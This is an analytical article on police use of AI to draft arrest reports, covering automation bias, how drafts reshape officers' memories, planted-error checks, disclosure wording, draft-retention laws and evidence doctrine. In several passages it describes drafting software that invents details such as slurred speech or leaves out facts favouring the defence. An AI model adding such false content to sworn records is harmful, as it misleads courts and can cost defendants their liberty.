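A student in the simulator had ten seconds to notice a gauge while steering, whereas an officer can read a sentence twice. More importantly, the officer was at the scene and has some memory of it. A trooper who reads that a driver smelled of alcohol, when the driver didn't, has a good chance of noticing. Officers therefore probably miss fewer false statements than the students did, at least about the central facts of an arrest. They are more likely to miss errors in smaller details, such as whether a driver admitted to "two beers" or "a few beers."

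Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft reminds the officer of them. If a driver stepped out of the car steadily and walked in a straight line to the patrol car, the defense would want that in the report. But nobody would have mentioned it aloud, so a draft based on audio would leave it out, and an officer checking the draft sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In another experiment that Aviation Today described, professional pilots received a false warning of an engine fire during a simulated flight. Nearly all shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, they said that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research,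 concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't cure it, and that it arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A trooper finishing a report between calls on a night shift is in a similar position.

Most of this evidence predates language models. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and noted that research on modern AI workplaces remains limited. Two recent studies come closer to officers' work because they involve people checking text. In one, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for harmful answers from a shopping chatbot, and an AI agent drafted their reports. They often accepted its drafts with little change. Those drafts weren't necessarily wrong, and nobody's liberty depended on them, but officers may be just as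 ready to leave a fluent draft alone.

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where staff made short news videos with help from an AI tool. The editor judged that the tool had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors. Staff had accepted those 11 errors and filmed the videos with them. This isn't an error rate, since the tool may also have supplied most of the content. But the journalists passed along mistakes that an editor could recognize, which is some support for having a supervisor read police reports too.

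### Does a second reader or a signature help?

Skitka's next experiment tested safeguards that resemble the police rules. She had 144 students do a similar simulation, some alone and some in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. That is discouraging for a department that relies on a second person, a rule requiring verification and a reminder at signing. But the second student is only loosely comparable to a supervisor. The student sat beside the first and had arithmetic problems to do at the same time, while a supervisor reads a finished document and can send it back.

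A signature, unlike a reminder, makes the officer answerable for mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied accountability among professional pilots in an article for the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. Making pilots accountable in the experiment did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

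An officer's signature on a court form has more serious consequences than anything in a simulator, so it may well encourage more care. But officers sign many forms, and a commissioner who sees only the signature can't tell whether the officer took it seriously or just typed a name to get to the next screen.

### How a draft can change what an officer remembers

Checking a draft against memory works only if reading the draft doesn't change the memory. The ACLU white paper *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) argues that it may, because information people receive after an event can change what they remember of it. Stanley wants officers to give their own account before they see any video or other evidence, especially after something as serious as a police shooting.

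His reasoning is partly about how many independent sources a court has. The recording is one and the officer's memory is another. If software drafts the report from the recording and the officer then approves it, the court has the recording and a summary of it. The officer's approval adds less than it seems to, because reading the summary may have altered the memory the officer used to check it.

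In the Gilbert case, the officer signed an acknowledgment certifying that the report was an accurate representation of "my recollection of the reported events." If reading the draft has shaped that recollection, the report will match it even where both are wrong.

Errors in DUI reports may be especially hard for officers to catch because these arrests follow a familiar pattern. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. An officer expects a drunk driver to have slurred speech, so if a draft added it to an otherwise accurate narrative, the officer might sincerely remember hearing it.

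Suggestion can affect hearing as well. Many people have struggled to make out a song lyric, read the words, and then heard them clearly, sometimes even when the printed words were wrong. Draft One displays the transcript next to the narrative while the officer edits, which makes checking easier, but an officer who replays a muffled remark after reading the transcript may hear what they expect from it. Listening to the recording before reading the transcript would be a better test.

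Unaided memory is unreliable too, which weakens Stanley's objection, and he concedes that people miss things that are obvious on a recording. The Oklahoma City sergeant who learned the color of the suspects' car from his draft ended up with a more complete report than he could have written alone. A detective looking for the car could use that detail whether or not the sergeant had heard the remark himself.

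A court deciding probable cause might care whether the officer heard a remark or only the microphone picked it up. An officer needs grounds at the time of the arrest, and a remark the officer didn't hear can't have been among the reasons for it. Stanley worries that an officer who lacked grounds could use such a remark to justify the arrest afterwards.

Both sides could get most of what they want if officers recorded their own account first, then checked it against the footage and kept the original alongside the corrections. Ian Adams gave similar advice on RTI International's podcast. He suggested that officers start with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, have the model organize it, and then review every sentence themselves. He thinks writing fixes an event in memory in a way that reviewing does not. Adams left police patrol almost ten years ago, and he said friends still call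 to ask about incidents he can't recall because he never wrote about them.

Stanley also accepts a limited use of AI in which an officer dictates an account and software transcribes and lightly cleans it up, as long as the department keeps the audio. Truleo promotes Field Notes for roughly this purpose. If the trooper who arrested Quidera dictated the narrative, the trooper gave an account before the software produced its version, so the memory problem was much smaller than it would have been with a draft made from camera audio.

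### Squirrel spies and other planted errors

Axon's Draft One has an "obvious errors" setting that departments can turn on to make sure officers at least read their drafts. It adds absurd sentences to the narrative. Examples in Axon's 2025 guide include an international spy network made up of "highly trained squirrels" and a suspect whose fate depends on a game of rock-paper-scissors. The sentences appear only after the officer accepts the draft, so an officer who reads only the preview won't see them. The officer must delete them before copying the narrative or submitting the report.

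Stanley quoted Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies had told the company they wouldn't use the planted-error setting. Phoenix, however, is using planted errors in its pilot so that officers "can't just check a box," as Councilwoman O'Brien told ABC15.

But an officer can delete the squirrels without knowing anything about the incident. A plausible mistake, such as a statement attributed to the wrong brother, looks like every other sentence in the report, so the officer can find it only by comparing the report with memory or the recording.

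A department learns little from the test. Suppose, for example, that half of its officers check drafts carefully and half skim them. Every careful officer finds the absurd sentence on the first attempt, and so do 95% of the skimmers. About 51% of the officers who pass are careful, compared with 50% before the test. A court learns even less, because the software blocks every report until that sentence is gone, and so every report the court receives has passed.

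The planted errors do keep officers from signing a draft unread, because they have to look for a ridiculous sentence first. Even an officer who only skims the draft would probably notice if the software had invented most of the arrest. Invention on that scale would best justify Fenzel's refusal to weigh a narrative, so a department that uses the setting has a partial answer to him.

A more realistic planted error would be a better test. The software could change the color of a car or the number of cues on an eye test, then block the report until the officer corrected it. This would show whether officers were checking facts, but an officer who read the false detail might later remember it as true when testifying. Departments could avoid that risk by running the test in training, on staged incidents.

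### Training and audits

DPS requires training before a trooper can use the software, but Garcia did not say what it covers. The content of training made a difference in Skitka's second experiment, where one group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. Those students followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 for students who had the ordinary training. But the added training did not significantly reduce the number of events they missed when the aid failed to announce them. Similar training might help officers reject invented facts but do less to help them notice what a draft leaves out.

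A detective named Lucas suggested to the COPS Office an exercise that could help with omissions. Someone acts out a scene, officers write a report by hand, and then the body camera's software writes one. Comparing the two would show officers what they saw that the microphone didn't pick up.

According to figures from the National Policing Institute, 44% of agencies had given none of their staff AI-specific training. Although 61% had a person or committee in charge of AI, fewer had decided what to do when an AI tool makes a mistake.

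A 2025 study of seven police agencies found that none had ongoing training or scheduled accuracy audits. The sample is small, and Boulder's monthly comparisons of reports with video show that some departments do more. But the lack of audits is a serious gap in the defense that police offer. An officer who misses an error doesn't know it, and neither does a supervisor who approves the report without watching the footage. The department can't know how often its review fails unless someone later compares a sample of finished reports with the recordings.

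## Disclosures, saved drafts and the rules that require them

A commissioner at an initial appearance can't see whether an officer checked an AI-drafted narrative. The only evidence may be the officer's brief statement about how the report was written, and a vendor or department often supplies the wording. California and Utah now require such disclosures. California also requires police to keep records that someone could later use to check whether a disclosure was true.

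### Three disclosures compared

ABC15 has published three disclosures from Maricopa County: the notice under the trooper's narrative, the acknowledgment in the Gilbert case, and the sample wording that Tom Van Dorn of the county attorney's office emailed to police on 10 November.

| What a court would want to know | Trooper's notice | Gilbert acknowledgment | County attorney's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
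| Who supplied the facts? | The officer alone | No answer | The officer: "provided by me" |
| What did the AI do? | Gave "assistance" | Generated the report | Helped with grammar, organization, formatting and clarity |
| Who checked the text? | No answer | The officer, "in detail" | The officer, including for completeness |
| Which tool was it? | Truleo | Draft One | No answer |

The trooper's notice is strongest on where the facts came from. If it is true, the software added none. "Assistance" could mean anything from fixing commas to writing every sentence, and nobody states in the notice that they read the finished text. The notice also refers to "the officer" in the third person, so it looks more like a label on the document than a promise from the trooper.

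The Gilbert acknowledgment, by contrast, doesn't show whether a given detail came from the officer's memory, a witness on the recording or a colleague. But the officer promises, in the first person, that the finished text matches "my recollection," which gives the court a named witness who vouches for it. The claim to have made "any necessary edits" is weaker, because an officer who changed nothing could also make it. In a March 2026 guide, Axon's default text continues with an offer to testify to the report's accuracy, which ABC15's quotation from the Gilbert report does not include.

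The county attorney's sample is the longest and most thorough. In it, the officer declares that AI was "solely" an administrative writing aid and did not independently establish facts, determine probable cause or reach investigative conclusions. The officer also claims to have verified the report's accuracy, completeness and consistency with the underlying information. The claim of completeness is valuable because it covers omissions, which neither of the other texts addresses directly.

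### Would the prosecutors' wording have satisfied Fenzel?

Fenzel wanted to know the "nature and extent" of the AI's contribution. The sample describes the nature fairly well but includes little about the extent. "Organization" and "narrative clarity" could refer to moving two sentences or to rewriting a rambling dictation from start to finish. Clarity is the riskiest item on the list, since deleting an officer's "I think" makes a sentence clearer but also more certain. Fenzel also noted that the trooper's original account was missing, and the sample would not have supplied it.

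He would probably have found probable cause anyway. He did so in Gilbert, where the disclosure gave less detail about the AI's role, and the sample includes the personal assurance of review that the trooper's notice lacked. He might still have called the weight of the evidence limited, because a court can't check any of the sample's claims from the sample alone. Van Dorn did not promise police that the sample would work.

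A more serious problem is that many officers could not truthfully sign it. A trooper who dictated a full account to Truleo and got back a tidier version probably could, but an officer who had Draft One write the narrative from body-camera audio could not, because software that composes the first draft does more than help with grammar. The claim that the officer provided all the facts would also be false if the draft included something that only a witness or another officer had said. The officer could fairly argue that the recording was part of "my investigation," the phrase the sample uses, and that the facts therefore derived from the investigation, but that would not mean the officer had provided them.

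This would be common in Maricopa County. Gilbert uses Draft One, and Phoenix's pilot allows drafts only from transcribed audio. If officers there pasted the sample under an ordinary Draft One narrative, they would give the court a false description of how they wrote it.

The promise about consistency with the underlying information could also cause trouble. According to Axon's March guide, permission to play recordings is off by default when a department creates a new type of user account, although the user can still read transcripts and generate drafts from them. An officer with such an account could sign a report without being able to watch the footage behind it.

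Departments could avoid these problems by having officers describe how they wrote each report. A trooper might write, "I dictated this account after the arrest, Truleo rewrote it, and the department has kept my dictation." This is shorter than the prosecutors' text, and a court could check it. An officer using Draft One would need a different statement that names the recordings and any details the officer added.

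### The penalty for disclosing

The court did not find probable cause because the trooper disclosed the use of AI, and police can easily leave out such a disclosure. Draft One can insert a notice at the top or bottom of each draft, but departments choose whether to turn this on, and officers can delete the notice before they file the report. Officers sign a separate acknowledgment inside the software. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson found in *Generative Suspicion* that it need not appear in the report that lawyers and judges read, according to Criminal Legal News.

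Some departments had chosen not to disclose AI use well before Fenzel's order. Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, cites a news investigation which found that police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off the disclosure settings. Some police chiefs did not know which of their reports AI had drafted, because officers pasted the text into reports they presented as their own. Fenzel's order gives other departments a new reason not to disclose AI use.

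Commissioners could remove the penalty by ignoring disclosures, but then nobody would learn anything from them. It would be better to ask every officer the same question. The Arizona Supreme Court could add a line to Form IV asking whether software drafted any of the narrative and what the officer gave it to work from. An officer who used software but answered "no" would be making a false statement to a court, a much bigger risk than officers now take by not volunteering a notice.

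### Records that could confirm a disclosure

Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police executives in October 2026 that agencies should be ready to say who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether they can prove how it was created. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reported the talk. A good disclosure covers the first two points, but the court has to trust the officer. The agency needs records to prove how the report was created.

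An audit trail records who used the software, when, and on which recordings. It could show, for example, that an officer who claimed to have dictated a narrative had generated it from camera audio. But the trail may not include the text the software wrote, so the department has to save the first draft to preserve that text. Comparing it with the signed report shows what the officer changed.

Even the first draft and the recording together may not show whether the software invented something. If the draft in a DUI case says "his speech was slurred" but nobody on the recording mentions his speech, the officer may have typed that observation into the software before generating the draft, or the model may have added it because drunk drivers often slur their words. A copy of what the officer typed would show which happened.

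According to Axon's guide, Draft One does not store the details that officers type or speak before it generates a draft. The audit trail shows only that an officer provided some. This is a serious gap for cases like Quidera's, because those details would normally include what the officer smelled and saw.

### What Axon's software keeps

In July 2025, the EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. At that time, the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. If an officer copied the finished text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgment or changed a setting, but not which words the software had written.

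It was also hard to identify the reports that involved AI. The EFF found no way for a department to export a list of them, so an auditor might have had to go through hundreds of officers' logs one at a time. Lafayette police told the EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because it required a disclosure in every report. It searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. A disclosure can therefore help a department supervise its officers, even if no judge reads it.

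When a reporter asked police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-drafted reports in August 2024, an Axon representative first explained that the software had no filter for finding them. Axon then exported the data itself, because it was tracking internally which reports used Draft One.

Axon designed Draft One not to keep first drafts. Its senior product manager for generative AI told police that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for them and their attorneys. Axon argued in a statement to Ars Technica that the software followed the way police had always worked, in which only the final, approved report was saved and open to legal requests. Another Axon executive pointed out that nobody makes officers save every version of a report they type in a word processor.

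An officer who rewrites a sentence can explain the change as the witness behind both versions, but lawyers can't question the software that wrote a Draft One first draft. The comparison with a word processor is therefore only partly right, though police officers have always deleted sentences and courts have managed without the discarded versions. Axon's remark about headaches explains why a vendor would delete drafts to please its customers, which isn't a reason for a court to be content without them.

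The product's March 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers a whole department, so an administrator no longer has to search officer by officer. The logs now include the user, the user's internet address, the recordings used for each draft, the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest. If the department's settings block an officer from drafting a felony report, and the officer relabels the incident and tries again, the logs will show both attempts.

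The guide also describes a feature for saving first drafts, which Axon planned to release in December 2025. In March the guide still used the future tense for the feature, but it gave detailed instructions. The feature saves the text that the officer saw before starting to edit. It does not save the versions between that draft and the final report, or the absurd errors that some departments have the software insert. Departments can delete saved drafts automatically along with the recordings they came from, or keep them indefinitely.

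Axon leaves this feature off by default, saying that departments may first need to update their record-keeping rules. The EFF's conclusion that there is no meaningful way to audit Draft One is out of date for departments that have turned the feature on. In other departments, the EFF's main complaint still holds, because nobody can tell from Axon's records which parts of a report the software wrote.

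Even the basic logs could expose a careless review. An adult reads prose at roughly 250 words a minute, so a 500-word narrative takes about two minutes to read. If the log shows that an officer signed the acknowledgment 30 seconds after requesting a draft of that length, the officer can't have reviewed it "in detail." A half-hour gap would prove much less, since the officer could have been doing something else.

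No one has reported what records Truleo's tool creates or which of them DPS keeps. Axon's logs don't show how the trooper in Quidera's case worked.

### What California and Utah require

Utah acted first, with the state legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI. The document must contain a disclaimer saying so, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Each agency must also have a policy listing which AI tools its employees may use and for which tasks. The law does not require police to keep logs or drafts.

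The Gilbert acknowledgment would probably satisfy Utah's rule. The trooper's notice would meet the disclaimer requirement but not the review requirement, unless the general certification on Form IV counted. If the assurance of review is what persuaded Fenzel in Gilbert, a very short rule that police could follow with almost no effort might have changed the outcome in Quidera's case.

California's law, Penal Code section 13663, requires more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. Each report written with AI must name every AI program the officer used and include a fixed sentence stating that the officer wrote it "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to verify that he or she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

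The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the report. The law also restricts what vendors can do with police data. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which could matter at trial.

California's law expressly defines artificial intelligence to include systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative enhanced by generative AI. The law would have applied if a California trooper had used Truleo that way.

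The required sentence would not have helped Fenzel, however. He complained that he could not tell whether AI had written the allegations "in whole or in part," and the wording "fully or in part" does not resolve that. The trooper's notice was more informative because it at least attributed the facts to the officer. The drafts saved under California's law could eventually settle the question, but the law does not require police to attach them to the papers for a first hearing.

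California's law also leaves a gap in what police must save. The audit trail has to identify "footage," which does not necessarily mean preserving it, and the law does not mention an officer's dictation or typed notes. An agency could apparently keep the first draft, delete the dictation it was based on and still comply. Someone investigating an invented detail could then see what the software wrote but not what the officer had dictated.

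The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and amendments narrowed the audit trail, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. Kate Chatfield, the association's executive director, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth," even when they contain errors or biases.

The law has already affected the market. When Newsom signed it, the EFF predicted that Axon would have to change Draft One or that officers would have to save the drafts themselves. In its guide, Axon attributes the feature for saving drafts to "new legislation." Departments in other states can now use it too. In December 2025, San Diego police told officers that the department did not authorize any AI tools for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*.

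### Attempts at further laws

Stephanie Pitcher, the state senator who sponsored Utah's 2025 law, tried to strengthen it the next year. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made police publish which safeguards their AI tools offered, such as planted errors and a minimum amount of editing. Agencies would also have had to state whether they required each safeguard, left it off or let employees bypass it.

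This would have let a defense lawyer or a judge look up what an officer's signature was likely to mean in a particular town. But the bill's penalty was weak, because a report could still be used as evidence if the agency had failed to comply. The Utah Senate passed the bill 28 to 0 on 25 February. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the House sent it back on 6 March and that it did not become law.

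In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that at least two states had laws on AI in police reports, and named only California and Utah. In Arizona, the rules known so far come from individual police departments, including the rules DPS described after Quidera's release. The state's prosecutors and courts can ask for more, but a sample disclosure in an email is not binding.

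New York University law school's Policing Project has drafted a model law for states. Like California's law, it would require police to keep first drafts and audit trails. It would also require them to tell both the prosecutor and the person under investigation that AI was used, according to Criminal Legal News. Under California's law, a suspect would instead learn this by reading the report.

### Prosecutors who refuse or pause AI-drafted reports

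Prosecutors can decline to use a report without waiting for a legislature to act. The King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle was the first in the country to announce publicly that it would not accept AI-drafted reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution. Daniel Clark, a chief deputy prosecutor, wrote a memo in September 2024 answering police agencies' questions about Draft One and general programs such as ChatGPT.

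Clark worried about what would happen if an officer signed a report with an error like the one about the absent officer and then repeated the error under oath. But in the memo, which GeekWire published, he hoped that prosecutors would be able to rely on AI-assisted reports "in the near future." Casey McNerthney, speaking for the office, told FOX 13 Seattle that the office wanted a human to write every report so that cases would hold up in court.

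Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reported that the policy was still in force in April 2025, and no outlet appears to have reported a change since. The article covered a complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had written internal reports with help from programs such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. The sergeant admitted to using AI, but not to giving it anything sensitive. Seattle's police department had cautioned officers against unsecured tools but had no AI policy of its own.

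Those were internal reports, so the sergeant may not have broken the prosecutors' rule. But the complaint illustrates a weakness in any such ban, because prosecutors can refuse only the reports they know involved AI. An officer who discloses AI use under a ban will have the report rejected, so officers have even more reason to stay silent than they do in Fenzel's court. Without logs to check, prosecutors have to rely on officers to obey the ban.

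Patrick Griffin, Connecticut's chief prosecutor, imposed a statewide moratorium with the support of the police chiefs' association and the state police. It applies to AI programs that "draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports," Mahony reported in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. The association's president estimated that fewer than five departments had explored the technology by then. One of them, New Haven, was testing Draft One on low-priority calls that did not end in an arrest.

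Griffin objects mostly to drafts made from camera audio. An officer's report depends on sights, smells and fear as well as sounds, and Griffin did not want officers "swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard." In the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Chief State’s Attorney’s Community Engagement Board Gets Updates on Legislation* (2026), he singled out the risk that software would attribute words to the wrong speaker and someone would go to prison as a result. These objections apply much less to a tool that tidies an officer's own dictation, although the moratorium seems worded broadly enough to cover that too.

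Captain Ryan Maynard of the Connecticut State Police, which has an option to use Draft One under a larger contract with Axon, was more confident. He argued that the software will not "fill in gaps" because it works only from the body camera's audio, but the King County error is evidence against that claim.

Other prosecutors have stopped short of a ban. Jones reported that Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, has urged police to be "cautious and restrained." Each department still has to decide what that means in practice.

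Connecticut's pause is supposed to be temporary. Griffin expected the state's police training council to study the subject and consider a policy, and no outlet appears to have reported that the moratorium has ended. Before it began, the state's public defenders had proposed a law that would have required officers to sign every page of an AI-drafted report and police to keep every draft, which is more than California requires. The moratorium made the proposal moot, and no such bill advanced in 2026. If prosecutors lift the pause before legislators return to the issue, Connecticut police could start using these tools with no state law requiring them to disclose their use or save a draft.

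## What AI drafting can change later in a criminal case

After the first hearing, prosecutors and defense lawyers have more time to find out how an officer wrote a report and more evidence to compare it with, such as camera footage, lab results and interviews. How closely anyone examines the report depends largely on whether the case is heading for a trial or a guilty plea.

### From the charging decision to a plea

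A prosecutor deciding whether to file charges usually starts with the police report. In a DUI case with a blood test, the result may matter more than anything the officer wrote. Without a blood test, the prosecutor depends on the officer's description of the driver, and a report that invents a detail such as slurred speech, or omits a fact that favored the driver, could turn a doubtful case into a charge.

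Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. In a plea bargain, the defendant admits guilt, usually in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence. Both sides decide what to offer or accept by estimating what would happen at trial. The report is their best guide to the officer's testimony, so it strongly influences that estimate. If the defendant accepts the offer, the officer never testifies, and no lawyer can ask the officer where a statement in the report came from.

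Defendants were also at the scene and can tell their lawyers if something in the report is false, but this protects some people better than others. A driver who had been drinking may not trust his own memory over an account written confidently in the first person. A public defender with dozens of misdemeanor clients may not have time to watch an hour of footage for each one. Even a defendant who is sure the report is wrong might sensibly accept a small fine rather than miss several days of work to fight it.

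All of this is equally true of a report an officer typed alone. AI drafting makes a difference if it introduces errors the officer would not have made or makes the officer less likely to notice them.

Some defendants have probably already pleaded guilty in cases with AI-drafted reports. In July 2024, Captain Brian Gossard of the Lafayette, Indiana, police wrote to Axon that he knew of no Draft One report that had gone through a live court hearing, but that he could "almost guarantee" such reports had been part of plea deals, according to emails obtained by Mother Jones (*Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools*, 2025). His department had turned off the notice that would have identified the reports as AI-drafted, so the defendants may not have known that AI was used.

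### What the defense can ask for

A defense lawyer who suspects that AI helped write a report will want the body-camera recording to check whether the report's statements are true. The lawyer will also want any saved inputs, drafts and logs to trace where those statements came from.

Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favors the defendant, and a first draft could contain some. For example, a draft made from camera audio might include a driver's remark that he had just come off a double shift, which might explain his red eyes, and the officer might delete it. The defense would want to know about both the remark and the deletion. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, warned that differences like this between the first draft and the final report could be especially important, Police1 reported. He also told chiefs to find out whether their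 vendors could still export these records years later.

The defense can't get records that police didn't keep. In Palm Beach County, Florida, where the sheriff's office labels its AI-drafted reports, defense attorneys Scott Skier and Nellie King have used the lack of a full audit trail to attack officers' credibility, according to Criminal Legal News. The article does not name a case or describe a result. A missing draft is a good subject for cross-examination, but a judge might not penalize police for failing to save it if no law required them to.

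California law requires police to save the first draft of an AI-assisted report but does not treat that draft as the officer's statement. Lawyers can normally confront a witness with earlier statements that conflict with the witness's testimony, and prosecutors could cite this law to argue that the draft is not such a statement. That seems fair, since the officer never said those words. But the officer chose which words to keep, and a lawyer could still ask about that choice.

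### Cross-examination and trial

If a case goes to trial, the report usually matters less. As Atstupenas told the chiefs, "The software does not testify." The report is hearsay when prosecutors offer it to prove what happened, so jurors generally hear from the officer instead.

The report still affects the officer's testimony. A trial may take place months after the arrest, and an officer who has made many similar arrests since then will probably reread the report before testifying. An officer who missed an invented detail when signing the report may then repeat it under oath.

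A defense lawyer can ask who wrote the narrative, what the software added and why the text differs from the recording. ABC News' *Police officers are using AI to write crime reports* reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, acknowledged in 2024 that prosecutors feared officers would answer, "The AI wrote that, I didn't." An officer who says this may be telling the truth, but also admits signing something false. If the officer defends the sentence instead, the recording may contradict it. An officer who wrote the report alone can say, "I remembered it wrong," which jurors may find easier to forgive.

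An officer's credibility problem can affect later cases. Prosecutors may have to disclose it to defense lawyers in those cases, or may stop calling the officer as a witness, which can end a police career.

AI drafting also complicates a standard way of challenging an officer's testimony. When officers testify to something that is not in their report, defense lawyers ask why they left it out, suggesting that they made it up later. This will come up more often with drafts made from audio, because they often omit what an officer saw or smelled. The officer will be able to say that the software left it out, but that amounts to admitting that he or she did not add an important observation while reviewing the draft.

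### When a false statement invalidates a warrant

Before trial, the defense can ask a judge to suppress evidence, which means excluding it from the trial because police obtained it unlawfully. The leading case on false statements by police is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Detectives in Dover, Delaware, wanted to search Jerome Franks's apartment as part of a rape investigation. They swore in a warrant affidavit that they had personally spoken to two people at his workplace, who said he often wore clothes like the attacker's. Franks's lawyer wanted to call witnesses to show that the detectives had never spoken to these two people, and that anything the two had told another officer was "somewhat different." The Delaware courts refused to hear this evidence because they did not allow anyone to challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit.

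The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the probable cause requirement would mean little if an officer could lie to get a warrant and still use whatever the search turned up. But it made such challenges difficult:

1. The defendant must identify the false statement and offer proof, such as sworn statements from witnesses.
2. The defendant must also allege that the officer made the statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough.
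3. The judge sets the false statement aside and considers whether the rest of the affidavit establishes probable cause. If it does, the challenge fails without a hearing.
4. If it doesn't, the judge holds a hearing, where the defendant must show that the officer more likely than not lied or was reckless.
5. If the defendant succeeds, the warrant is void, and prosecutors can't use the evidence that police found with it.

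Defendants sometimes win. A federal trial court suppressed a DNA sample from Allen Brown, an accused bank robber, because it found the warrant affidavit recklessly false, according to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the decision.

*Franks* would be of little direct use to Quidera, because the trooper arrested him without a warrant. Whether that arrest was lawful depends on what the trooper knew at the roadside. A false sentence added to the paperwork afterwards could affect how long Quidera stayed in jail, but it couldn't make a lawful arrest unlawful. The test matters more when police use an AI-drafted narrative to get a warrant, such as one to search a phone or to draw blood from a driver who refuses a breath test.

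### One invented sentence

Suppose an officer stops a driver at 1 a.m. for a broken taillight. The driver smells faintly of alcohol, admits to one beer and refuses all tests. The officer dictates these facts, and the software adds a sentence about slurred speech, although the driver speaks clearly on the body-camera recording. The officer signs the affidavit without noticing the addition, a judge issues a warrant for a blood sample, and the result is over the legal limit.

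The defense can use the recording to prove that the sentence is false. Without that sentence, the affidavit contains a faint smell, one beer, a refusal and a taillight that has nothing to do with drinking. A judge could well decide that this is not enough for probable cause. If the software had added slurred speech to a narrative like the one in Quidera's case, the challenge would fail at this point, because the speed, the driving on the shoulder and the eye test would establish probable cause without it.

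The outcome then depends on the officer's state of mind. If the officer read the draft, compared it with the notes and the footage, and overlooked one short sentence, the mistake is negligence at most. The blood result stays in the case, even though the AI software generated part of the evidence that justified the blood draw, and that part was false.

Now suppose that the officer had deleted the same invented sentence from two other reports that month, and signed this one without reading it. That looks reckless. The U.S. Supreme Court did not define recklessness in *Franks*, but many lower courts ask whether the officer had serious doubts about a statement or obvious reasons to doubt it. An officer who has twice caught the software inventing slurred speech has an obvious reason to look for it again. (If the officer saw the sentence and left it in because it helped, the falsehood was deliberate.)

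An officer who signs without reading but has never known the software to make a mistake is harder to classify. Prosecutors could argue that this officer sincerely trusted the draft and so had no doubts to disregard. By that argument, recklessness becomes harder to prove as an officer's automation bias grows. Atstupenas described how such trust develops as an officer checks the first few drafts closely, finds nothing wrong, and gradually stops looking.

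The defense has a better argument in the wording of *Franks*. The majority wrote that an affidavit need not be correct in every detail, but that the officer must have "believed or appropriately accepted" the information as true. An officer who hasn't read a sentence can't believe it, and it is hard to see how accepting it unread could be appropriate when the officer was there and could have checked it in seconds. A judge should therefore treat signing an unread affidavit as reckless, though no published decision appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI-drafted one.

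Prosecutors might also compare the software to an informant. Under *Franks*, only the officer's own dishonesty or recklessness can invalidate a warrant, so a private informant's lie does not invalidate it if the officer reasonably believed the lie. But an informant claims to know something about the crime, while the software has only the information that the officer and the recording supply. It is closer to a writing tool that sometimes adds words, so the officer using it should check the report.

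Saved drafts and logs could help either side. A log showing that the officer signed the report within seconds would support a claim of recklessness. A first draft that mentioned slurred speech would help clear an honest officer of lying, because it would show that the software had added the detail.

### Are known software faults systemic errors?

*Franks* gives defendants no remedy for ordinary carelessness. Fradella and White argue that mistakes caused by known faults in police software deserve different treatment because they are systemic. A software fault can recur in every department that uses the program, unlike an officer's mishearing of a name in a single case.

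The best support for their argument is *Herring v. United States* (2009). An officer arrested a man on a warrant listed in a neighboring county's database, then searched him and found drugs and a gun. Minutes later, police learned that the warrant was no longer in force and that a law enforcement employee had failed to update the record, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. The U.S. Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence. It reasoned that courts suppress evidence to deter police misconduct, and that a single bookkeeping error was not serious enough to justify doing so. But it left open suppression for "recurring or systemic negligence" in some circumstances.

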